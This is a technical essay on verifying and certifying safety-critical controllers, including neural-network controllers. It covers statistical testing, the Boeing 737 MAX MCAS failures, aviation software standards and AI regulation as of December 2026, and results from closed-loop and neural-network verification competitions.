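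Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and even if the formula applied, it would require 3.7 million samples for the drone network with 18,400 weights. It is simpler to finish training the network first and then test it on new scenarios. About 1,400 runs without a failure give the same ε and β.

Curcio and colleagues build this test into training. Their program tests each candidate network on random simulated scenarios and uses any failures to improve the next candidate. For their simulated humanoid, the certificate establishes, with a chosen confidence, that the probability of a fall is at most ε in scenarios drawn from their model of the environment. This is weaker than their claim that the humanoid is guaranteed never to fall, whatever its initial state.

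Testing more candidate controllers increases the chance of accepting a bad one. If a bad controller has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one of 20 bad controllers passes is 64%. An engineer who expects to test many candidates therefore has to set a stricter limit than 5% for each test.

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and other statisticians developed from the 1990s onwards, puts an error bound on any predictor, including a neural network. Suppose a network predicts the plant's deviation one second ahead. The engineer records its largest error in each of 99 runs and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the next run is statistically like the other 99, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no greater than the 95th error on the list.

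The guarantee requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. This is slightly weaker than independence and needs no knowledge of the distribution. But the 95% is an average over all conditions, so if 4% of runs take place in fog, the bound could fail in every one of them. Feedback can also break exchangeability, because a guard that uses the bound to override commands takes the plant to states that the 99 runs didn't visit. Bounding the chance of failure at one in a billion would take about a billion runs, so Butler and Finelli's argument applies to conformal prediction too.

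### Updates, new conditions and clusters

A new version of the software may fail in new ways. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore accepts tests as evidence for a reliability claim only if they were run on the version the claim is about. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts three versions of Waymo's software in eleven months, over an estimated 116 million miles, or about 39 million miles per version on average. Even if a version had no deaths over that distance, we could conclude only that its death rate is at most seven times that of human drivers. The distance is plenty for assessing injury rates, since human drivers would have had almost 150 injury crashes over it.

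Waymo pools data from all its software versions and argues that splitting the data would reduce its statistical power. That is true, but a pooled rate is slow to show a change in safety. If an update tripled the rate of injury crashes, the fleet would have about eight such crashes in the first week instead of three, but the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. Someone therefore has to track the rate for each version as well as the pooled rate.

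Miles driven before a change still have some value as evidence if there is reason to think the change did no harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate that value for a car that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios fall from 14% of the total to 9%. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter data soon stops helping. The paper leaves software changes for future work, although Zhao and colleagues had already proposed a similar calculation for new software versions.

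A company can also limit harm while it collects new evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes staged deployment, in which the company expands its fleet only as fast as the fleet's record of safe operation supports a conservative prediction for the next stage.

Conditions can change without any decision by the company. Waymo's record includes almost no snow, and its human benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The rule of three bounds the failure rate for the mixture of conditions in the test, and a small change in that mixture can change the rate a lot if most failures come from a rare condition.

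Zhao and colleagues also assume that each mile is independent of every other. They call this an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, but it is a poor one for hazards that affect the whole fleet at once. Suppose a controller fails only in ice storms, and its city has one every ten years on average. A fleet of 3,000 cars and a fleet of 30,000 would each have a 90% chance of seeing no ice storm in the first year. In a year without a storm, the larger fleet would drive ten times as many miles but provide no more evidence about how the controller handles ice. When a storm did come, the larger fleet would have ten times as many cars on the road.

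## The case for assuring the whole system and its development

Proofs and run-time guards check a controller against a specification, but they cannot show that the specification itself is wrong. Tests reveal such an error only after something has failed. System-safety engineers therefore also examine where the requirements came from, how people will use the system, and how its maker developed and checked it. Nancy Leveson of MIT, the best-known advocate of this view, argues that many accidents happen while the software does exactly what its requirements say. A correct proof that the controller meets its requirements can therefore miss the cause of an accident.

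### Accidents without a broken part

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The same sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody included it in the software requirements, and the programmers had made the landing routine start early to even out the processor's workload. The software mistook the false signals for a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. This is only the most likely explanation, because nobody recovered the spacecraft, but it would mean that the lander was lost without any part failing.

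In a less serious case, an anti-theft device that a rental company had fitted to its cars stopped a ferry system in Washington State. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, including those parked on a moving ferry. The crews had to wait for tow trucks to clear the decks.

Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into components, estimates how often each will fail, and combines the estimates. Leveson objects that this works only if components behave the same in isolation as together and no feedback connects them. She treats safety as a control problem instead. In her model, controllers include software, pilots, managers and regulators, and an accident happens when they fail to keep the process within its safety constraints.

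The running example can fail in the same way. Suppose the requirement is to command −2 times the measured deviation, up to a limit of 1, and the software meets this requirement exactly. If the sensor reads 0.2 too high and a = 1.5, the controller pushes the plant away from the target even when it starts exactly there, and the plant never returns, even without any disturbance.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

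Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Both crews had been struggling against a feedback controller called MCAS.

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS was meant to counter this. It measured the angle of attack with a vane on the fuselage and acted through the stabiliser, the horizontal tail surface that sets the aircraft's trim. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), in manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down when the measured angle passed a threshold, and moved it back once the angle had fallen again.

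The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right. A replacement vane had not been calibrated properly, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Normally, lowering the nose would have reduced the reading and ended the command, but with such a large error, the reading stayed above the threshold even in ordinary flight.

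MCAS also had a lot of authority over the stabiliser. When it was extended to lower speeds in 2016, Boeing raised the limit on stabiliser movement from about 0.6 degrees per activation to about 2.5. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after they finished, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. If a pilot reversed 80% of each 2.5-degree movement, half a degree would remain each time, adding up to 2.5 degrees after five activations. The Lion Air crew faced more than 20 activations in six minutes and did not fully counter the last few.

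The Ethiopian crew cut off power to the stabiliser, as the emergency procedure required. By then the aircraft was out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief trim commands from the pilots, which suggests the power was back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the nose dropped.

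Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS activation "major", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating any cause. But a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off airspeed and altitude alerts and the stick shaker, which warns of a stall. The crews had to find the right procedure amid these warnings, and the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered their combined effect.

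If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, the rule against fatal single failures would have prohibited a design that relied on one vane. Boeing had reason to consider that rating as early as 2012, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing assumed pilots would react within four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

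In June 2016, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues, "What happens when we have faulty AOA [angle of attack] or Mach number?" Another replied that "MCAS shuts down immediately", which was untrue. At a review meeting a week later, participants discussed both repeated activation and false readings and decided that neither required a redesign. The minutes record "no real requirement violation".

After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare the readings from both vanes. Air101 (2019) reported that the FAA's deputy administrator told Congress MCAS would not operate if the readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. As with Auto GCAS, shutting down is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without the system.

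### STPA on one command

Leveson's method for finding such problems during design is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The handbook applies it to an aircraft's automatic brakes, and the single command "brake" can illustrate all four steps.

The analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an aircraft leaving the runway. They then draw the control structure. The crew arms the autobrake, the autobrake commands the wheel brakes, and switches on the landing gear detect when the wheels are carrying weight. In the third step, they ask how the command could be unsafe:

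| Way of being unsafe | Example for "brake" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The aircraft lands with the autobrake armed, and no braking follows |
| Given | The autobrake brakes during a normal take-off |
| Given at the wrong time | Braking starts too late after touchdown |
| Wrong duration | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Each row names a context, because braking is dangerous only in some situations. The fourth step looks for reasons each unsafe command might occur. For the first row, one reason is that the autobrake has no signal that the aircraft has landed. Something similar happened in Moscow in 2012, when a Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that its weight switches did not trip, which kept its thrust reversers from deploying. The pilots, who expected reverse thrust, raised engine power to stop sooner, and the aircraft accelerated into an embankment.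 An engineer who finds this possibility in the analysis can require a second way of detecting a landing.

For MCAS, the third step would have produced "nose-down trim when the angle of attack is normal", which Boeing had already listed. Boeing erred at the fourth step by testing the pilots' response without considering what had caused the activation. An analyst who traced the cause to a false vane reading would have had good reason to ask what else that reading affects in the cockpit.

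An analyst in 2012 would not have known about the vane, as we do. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. But they developed and teach the method, and their footnote for this claim refers to MIT workshops on it. STPA also doesn't estimate the probability of an accident, and it can't show that the analysts have thought of every scenario.

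### Would a formal specification have caught it?

Advocates of proof reply that writing requirements in mathematical form is a good way to find missing ones. Some support comes from Leveson's co-author Thomas. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012), he noted that STPA had no formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc, and he set out to supply that structure. His *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists checks for completeness and consistency among the benefits.

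In the brake example, suppose three yes-or-no facts matter: whether the aircraft has landed, whether the crew has rejected a take-off, and whether the autobrake is armed. These facts give eight contexts, and for each one the analysts record whether braking is hazardous and whether failing to brake is hazardous. A program can then list any contexts the analysts skipped and any in which both choices are hazardous, where no software could be safe.

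*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris, for which engineers formalised 20 requirements. Monitors derived from these requirements detected faults that the team injected. But formalisation alone was not enough here, because experiments on a physical test-bed showed that requirements which had looked satisfactory in simulation did not match the limits of the hardware.

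The 737 MAX is a harder test. A proof that MCAS follows its trigger rule would have succeeded. The most promising alternative is the claim in the engineer's reply of June 2016, which can be written as

□(vane faulty → no nose-down command)

A verifier would have rejected this at once if its model had allowed for errors in the vane's reading. Verification would also have shown that no program could meet MCAS's requirements from that reading alone. MCAS had to act when the true angle was high. But a reading of 15 degrees can come from a true angle of 15, when MCAS must act, or from a true angle of −5 and an error of 20, when it must not. A check for implausible values might have caught the 74.5 degrees recorded on the Ethiopian flight, but probably not the Lion Air error.

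A limit on total trim would have worked as well:

□(true angle normal → total nose-down trim by MCAS ≤ what the pilots can hold with the column)

This fails because MCAS could activate again after every partial correction. Boeing's requirements on this were too vague for a verifier to check. One was that MCAS should have no objectionable interaction with the piloting of the aircraft. The House committee concluded that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements.

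Two properties that an engineer could have written in 2016 would have caught the technical fault, but neither would have corrected the assumption about the crew. A valid proof might have shown that the aircraft is safe if the pilots react within four seconds, but only experiments with pilots and a full set of alarms could show that real crews take longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators, who found that Boeing's assumptions about crew response and the repeated activations were incorrect.

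### DO-178C, DO-333 and assurance cases

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard that both the FAA and EASA accept, ties the rigour of development to the hazard rating. Software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure is level A, and the hazardous, major and minor ratings correspond to levels B, C and D. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26.

Developers start from the system's requirements, refine them into detailed software requirements, and write code to meet those. They must be able to trace every piece of code to a requirement, and every requirement to code and tests. If the tests leave some code unexecuted, either a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there.

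At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A simplified MCAS trigger has three conditions: flaps retracted, autopilot off and measured angle above the threshold. Four tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and one with each condition false in turn. A correct program passes all four, but none of them checks what happens when the vane reads 20 degrees too high. DO-178C takes the system's requirements as given, and other standards cover the hazard assessment that produces them.

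DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. They must show that the method is sound and justify its assumptions, and they must still run tests on the actual flight computer. Airbus has used proofs in place of some unit tests since the A380. Such a proof can establish that the code computes u = −2x, but DO-333 doesn't require a closed-loop proof that this command keeps the plant within 0.6 of its target.

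An *assurance case* connects these pieces. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and engineers often draw it as a tree of claims with evidence at the ends. For the running example, the top claim might be that the deviation stays below 0.6, supported by four others:

- The closed loop is safe if a is at most 1.5, disturbances are at most 0.1 and the sensor is accurate (the Lyapunov proof).
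- These bounds hold for this plant (measurements and maintenance records).
- The code computes the intended command on time (a DO-333 proof and timing tests).
- Someone will notice if a bound stops being true (monitoring in service).

This layout makes gaps easier to see, since anyone can ask what supports the second claim. It also works for systems with learned components. For example, Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose assurance case combines fault handling, run-time monitoring and formal verification of the neural networks that interpret its sonar.

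An assurance case can look complete and still be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. An official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. An assurance case therefore needs reviewers who try to refute it.

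### Learning assurance

Trained networks don't fit DO-178C's chain from requirement to code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain two of the reasons in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. People can't interpret the individual weights, so nobody can trace a weight to the requirement it serves. Coverage is also uninformative, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%.

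The tanh network from earlier, u = −6·tanh(x/2), shows both problems. It has only one line of code, so one test covers it. Changing the 6 to 60 would completely change the behaviour but not the coverage. The 6 came from training, so no requirement explains it, even though it makes deviations above 5.97 grow without limit.

EASA's replacement is *learning assurance*, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and training. It is meant to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements and perform well enough on new and slightly altered inputs. Developers must document where the data came from, show that the data cover the intended operating conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data. They then freeze the model and check that converting it for the aircraft's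 computer hasn't changed its behaviour. EASA draws this process as a W, adding a second V for data and training to the usual V of design and verification.

One objective asks for a measurable bound on generalisation, meaning how much worse the model may do on new inputs. A basic result from statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, shows what such a bound involves. If errors lie between 0 and 1, the average over N independent test inputs is within ε of the true average, with confidence 1 − δ, when

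N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and 99% confidence, this takes about 26,500 inputs. The bound covers only the average error on inputs like those in the test, so it doesn't show that the closed loop is safe. EASA (2024) reported on a two-year research project on how developers might demonstrate generalisation, robustness and representative data in practice.

The FAA is uneasy about relying on the development process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wants evidence about the trained model itself, such as its expected error and how much small input changes affect its output. The FAA is also proceeding one application at a time. In an early case, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function whose suggestions the pilot can ignore.

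### Where the rules stand in December 2026

EASA divides AI into three levels. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 works with them as a team, and Level 3 is advanced automation, which may operate without a person present.

| Document | Status | Automation covered | Learning covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; EASA has yet to answer comments | Levels 1 and 2 | Supervised and unsupervised |
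| EASA's concept paper of June 2026 | Guidance | Extended to Level 3 | Extended to reinforcement learning |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Crewed and uncrewed aircraft, up to software level C | Supervised, with the model fixed after training |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | No limit by level | Machine learning generally, with most detail on data sets |
| EU AI Act | In force, with the main high-risk duties postponed | Any | Any |

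None of these documents requires a proof about the closed loop. EASA is considering formal analysis of neural networks and run-time monitors as acceptable evidence, but developers may use other methods.

In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. It plans to cover reinforcement learning and generative AI later, according to Unmanned Airspace. Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, September 2026). The UK CAA has consulted on its own special condition, *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, because existing specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover machine learning.

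The industry hopes that both EASA and the FAA will accept the ED-324/ARP6983 standard. The drafting committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and was aiming for June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for a separate report on what reinforcement learning would require. There is therefore no finished aviation standard for a civil flight controller trained by reinforcement learning, as the drone-racing and tokamak networks were.

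ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles. It calls for manufacturers to provide an assurance argument that covers data, training, testing and monitoring in service. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard needs.

In July 2026, the European Union postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems because the supporting standards were late. These duties include risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to safety components in critical infrastructure such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in products such as medical devices. An AI system that only assists users or improves performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters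 into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

White & Case also list machinery and aviation equipment under the August 2028 date, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* ties that date to Section A of the Act's first annex. Aircraft and cars are in Section B, and the new law moved machinery there too. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by the same date. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, it only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it makes new aviation rules.

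ED-324 is limited to level C, which is meant to keep machine learning out of the most dangerous functions, but this works only if the hazard rating is right. A "major" failure condition normally leads to level C, and Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation as major. A machine-learned version of MCAS with the same rating could therefore have fallen within the draft standard's scope.

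## Whether proofs scale to the controllers people want to deploy

No aviation rule yet requires a proof about the closed loop, and such a rule would be of little use if nobody could supply the proof. Optimists point out that the tools get faster every year and that Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov certified a ten-state drone controller in 2026. Sceptics reply that the networks are small and the plants come from textbooks. Akinwande and colleagues, who build such tools, concede much of this, writing that the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

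### Twelve benchmarks, four tools

The best public evidence comes from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition in which developers run their verification tools on a shared set of closed loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes the eighth round, which had four tools and 12 benchmarks. The largest plants have 12 states, and no network has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

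CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, produced the most complete results. "Refuted" in the table means that CORA found a run that violates the requirement, which is as conclusive as a proof.

| Benchmark | States | Time covered | CORA's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved |
| Cart on a spring (three controllers) | 4 | 5 or 20 s | All three proved |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | Proved |
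| Aircraft collision avoidance (eight cases) | 3 | 10 s | Three proved, five refuted |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Proved |
| Double pendulum (two controllers) | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | One refuted, one unknown |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | Refuted |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unknown |
| Robot navigation (two controllers) | 4 | 6 s | Both proved |
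| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proved for fewer starting states |

Of the 23 instances, 14 are proved, 7 are refuted and 2 are unknown. The proof for the pole on a cart covers only 40% of the required range in each of four variables, so it covers about 2.6% of the required starting set.

There was a definite answer in 21 of 23 cases, but several of these answers depend on the choice of tool. CORA proved the quadrotor requirement in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, a tool from the University of Illinois, took 58 minutes and had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach, from an international team, proved it only after shrinking each starting range a hundredfold. The other two tools both found a proof for the double pendulum that CORA failed to prove.

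The starting sets are also often very small. In the attitude benchmark, each of the six state variables starts within a range 0.01 wide, and CORA takes about five seconds to complete the proof. Covering a range one unit wide in every variable with boxes of that size would take 10¹² proofs, or about 165,000 years of computation. Larger boxes would work in places and many computers could share the job, but the amount of computation would still be very large.

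The organisers reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the verdicts hardly changed. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach finished the double pendulum in 14 minutes instead of 40 after its developers rewrote some of its libraries.

### What the cruise-control proof covers

In the cruise-control benchmark, one car follows another along a straight road. Each car has a position, a speed v and an acceleration a, which responds to a command c with a lag:

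da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

The last term is air drag. The following car starts 10 to 11 metres along the road, travelling at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The lead car starts at 90 to 110 metres, travelling at 32 to 32.2 metres per second. Neither car is accelerating at first, and then the lead car brakes with a command of −2.

Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's command. It reads that car's speed, the distance between the cars, their difference in speed, and two fixed settings. Over the next five seconds, the distance must satisfy

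distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × (speed of the following car)

At 30 metres per second, the rule requires a distance of 52 metres, and the initial distance is at least 79 metres. All four tools proved that the network satisfies the rule, each in at most 3.2 seconds.

These are closed-loop proofs, and each covers infinitely many starting states, but the requirement is easy to meet. If the following car ignored the lead car and held its speed, the distance after five seconds would still be at least 67 metres, and the car would break the rule only after about 6.6 seconds. The proof rules out some bad behaviour, since a steady command of +1 could break the rule within five seconds, but it doesn't show that the network ever brakes.

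### The docking set that blew up

The docking benchmark has only four states and linear equations of motion, and so far no tool has proved it in full. A small spacecraft approaches another under a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. It starts 70 to 106 metres away along each of two axes, moving at up to 0.28 metres per second along each. A network with two layers of 256 neurons commands its thrusters once a second.

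Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA could not prove anything because its computed set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the curved speed limit, which is unlike any other requirement in the competition. The starting ranges probably matter as well. At the corner of those ranges closest to the limit, the fastest allowed start is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, which leaves a margin of only 7 millimetres per second for any overestimate in the computed sets. JuliaReach succeeded after its developers halved the starting speeds, which raises that margin to 205 millimetres per second.

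The number of states therefore predicts difficulty poorly. Difficulty also depends on the margin in the requirement and on the number of control steps, since the sets can grow at every step. The pole on a cart takes 500 steps to cover its ten seconds, while the quadrotor takes 50 to cover its five seconds.

### CLIPPER and the discrete-time results

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues presented CLIPPER, which joins the network and the plant's equations into one graph covering every time step. CLIPPER can then compute straight-line bounds like CROWN's through the whole graph. When the bounds are too loose, it splits a neuron or the range of a state variable, and it can split a state at later time steps as well as at the start. In a test with a fixed number of pieces, splitting at later steps made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller.

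CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 instances from the 2025 competition, and CORA, the next best, solved 8. But four of the 12 requirements are false, and a tool gets credit on those just for computing a reachable set. Of the eight true requirements, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. No tool proved the other two, which concern the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft.

CLIPPER was between 3.5 and 1,000 times faster than two older tools that encode the network as an integer program. On the unicycle, one of those tools took four and a half hours, while CLIPPER took 79 seconds. CORA took only 13 seconds, probably because its slanted shapes fit a rotating set better than CLIPPER's upright boxes.

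CORA's failure on the quadrotor looks odd next to its 33-second proof at ARCH-COMP, but these were different problems. A real plant keeps moving between commands. Continuous-time tools therefore have to bound its motion throughout each interval. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) does this by alternating between two steps, bounding the network's command and then following the plant while that command stays fixed. CLIPPER instead works with a discrete-time version of the plant,

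next x = x + (rate of change) × (time step)

which assumes that the rate stays constant throughout the step. Akinwande and colleagues ran CORA and the other tools on this version too.

The cart on a spring shows how much a discrete-time model can change the result. Without friction or control, the cart oscillates forever at the same amplitude. In the discrete-time version, each step of length h multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + h²). With one-second steps, the amplitude grows by 41% per step, and the spinning weight inside the cart, its only means of control, is too weak to cancel this growth. From every allowed starting state, the cart leaves the permitted range at the third step, whatever the network commands. In continuous time, three tools proved that the cart stays within the range for 20 seconds.

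Akinwande and colleagues give a one-second step for this instance and also list it as proved. The two claims can't both be right, so they may have used a shorter step than they state. This doesn't affect the comparison with CORA, because they list CORA as proving the instance too.

Three other requirements that CORA proved in continuous time count as false in the discrete-time comparison. In a third version of the problem, immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously, and it refuted the single-pendulum requirement that the other three tools proved. A score on one version is therefore weak evidence about another. The version with continuous motion and sampled commands is closest to how a computer controls a plant.

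### Much larger networks, checked in isolation

Tools that check a network without its plant handle much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 such tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. One benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 1,800 in the cruise-control network.

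Most of these instances are a simpler kind of problem than the quadrotor benchmark. In a typical one, the tool checks whether a slight change to the pixels of one photograph can change the label, so it has to bound the network's output only once, over a tiny set of inputs. In the quadrotor benchmark it has to do this 50 times in a row, and each time the input set includes the excess from all the earlier steps.

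A Lyapunov function or barrier certificate avoids the repetition, because a single check covers every state. The two VNN-COMP benchmarks of this kind also use small networks, one with 275 parameters and the other with between 1,000 and 4,000, for plants with two to six state variables. The first benchmark replaces the drone's equations with a small network that imitates the drone, so a proof would apply to that network rather than to the equations.

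Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce a proof that others can check.

### Training for verifiability

The largest gain in the ARCH-COMP results came from changing the controller. In the navigation benchmark, a robot starts near (3, 3) and has six seconds to reach the area around (0, 0) without entering a square obstacle. The organisers supplied two networks of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other with a method that used a set of nearby states at each training step instead of a single state.

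| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| CLIPPER (discrete time) | 865 s | 106 s |

CORA's 180-fold gain is the largest by far. Its developers also work on this kind of training, so the training may suit CORA's way of representing sets. But every tool in the table did better on the second network, running at least six times faster where both times are known.

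In the running example, the choice of controller strongly affects how hard verification is. With a = 1.5, steps of 0.1 seconds, no actuator limit and a tool that tracks only the ranges of x and u, the computed range widens by a factor of 1.15 + 0.1k at each step. After eight steps, it is 11 times its original width for a gain of 2 and 88 times for a gain of 6. The true range shrinks in both cases, to 66% of its original width for the lower gain and less than 1% for the higher one. The steeper controller is therefore better at removing deviations but much harder to verify with this tool. Training on sets tends to favour networks whose commands change little between neighbouring states, which limits the growth of the computed range.

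Several groups now put the verifier inside the training loop. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) computes reachable sets at every training step and adjusts the network to keep those sets within the requirement. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains a controller and its certificate together to make the certified region as large as possible, then uses α,β-CROWN for the final proof. In the experiments in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training on whole sets of inputs made controllers provably robust to large perturbations, while training on the worst inputs an attack could find made them more robust only to the same kind of attack.

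### Whether verifiability costs performance

Training image classifiers for provable robustness clearly lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When the training allows each colour value to change by up to 2 parts in 255, the standard network classifies 84% of the original images correctly. When it allows changes of up to 8 parts in 255, accuracy falls to 57%. Ordinary networks get well over 90%.

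Larger networks can also be harder to verify. At the smaller tolerance, a wider network was 85% accurate, slightly better than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN could prove it robust on only 60% of images, compared with 66% for the standard network. The wider network may not be less robust, because the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 14% of images for that network and only 7% for the standard one. If the wider network is robust on all the images that timed out, it is the more robust of the two.

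Training on sets may reduce performance less in control, because a good controller often responds smoothly anyway. Both navigation networks provably reach the goal, so training on sets did not hurt performance on the requirement. The organisers did not compare the two robots' speed or efficiency.

Kresse and colleagues report that their cell-based controllers, whose reachable sets are much easier to compute, perform about as well as ordinary networks on hard simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid. The evidence comes from earlier work by members of the same team and covers only performance; nobody has yet shown a closed-loop proof for the humanoid. Making controllers easier to verify therefore seems to reduce performance little in those tested so far, but researchers have measured this mainly in simulation.

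### AI systems that write proofs

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs, which matters more for scaling than any single tool. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* presents a prover that settled 183 of 189 formal statements about short programs, proving 160 and showing that 23 were false. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) applies language models to systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The models completed the proofs for all five case studies, none of which earlier automatic methods could handle, and also found the controller for four of them.

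AI can also build the verifiers. A Stony Brook University team used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to write a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second at VNN-COMP with no incorrect results. It solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which has been in development for years.

Much of the difficulty in verifying a closed loop is finding the right idea, such as a Lyapunov function, a barrier or a way to rearrange a formula. AI systems are well suited to this search because a checker can reject every wrong guess. *BarrierBench* (2025) tests language models on finding barrier certificates. A good idea can also stop the computed sets from growing, as combining terms before bounding them did in the running example.

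Some of the growth may be unavoidable, though. Checking a ReLU network is NP-complete, as Sasaki and colleagues note. A counterexample is just one input, but a proof that none exists may have to cover a huge number of cases. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, some networks have no short proof of safety in any system of logic. These are worst cases, and training for verifiability is a way to avoid them.

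Proof assistants, the programs that check such proofs, were not designed to hold millions of numbers, and Daggitt (2026) warns that writing a network inside one may crash it. The network therefore needs a specialised solver outside the proof assistant, and people have to trust that solver unless it produces evidence that a small program can check.

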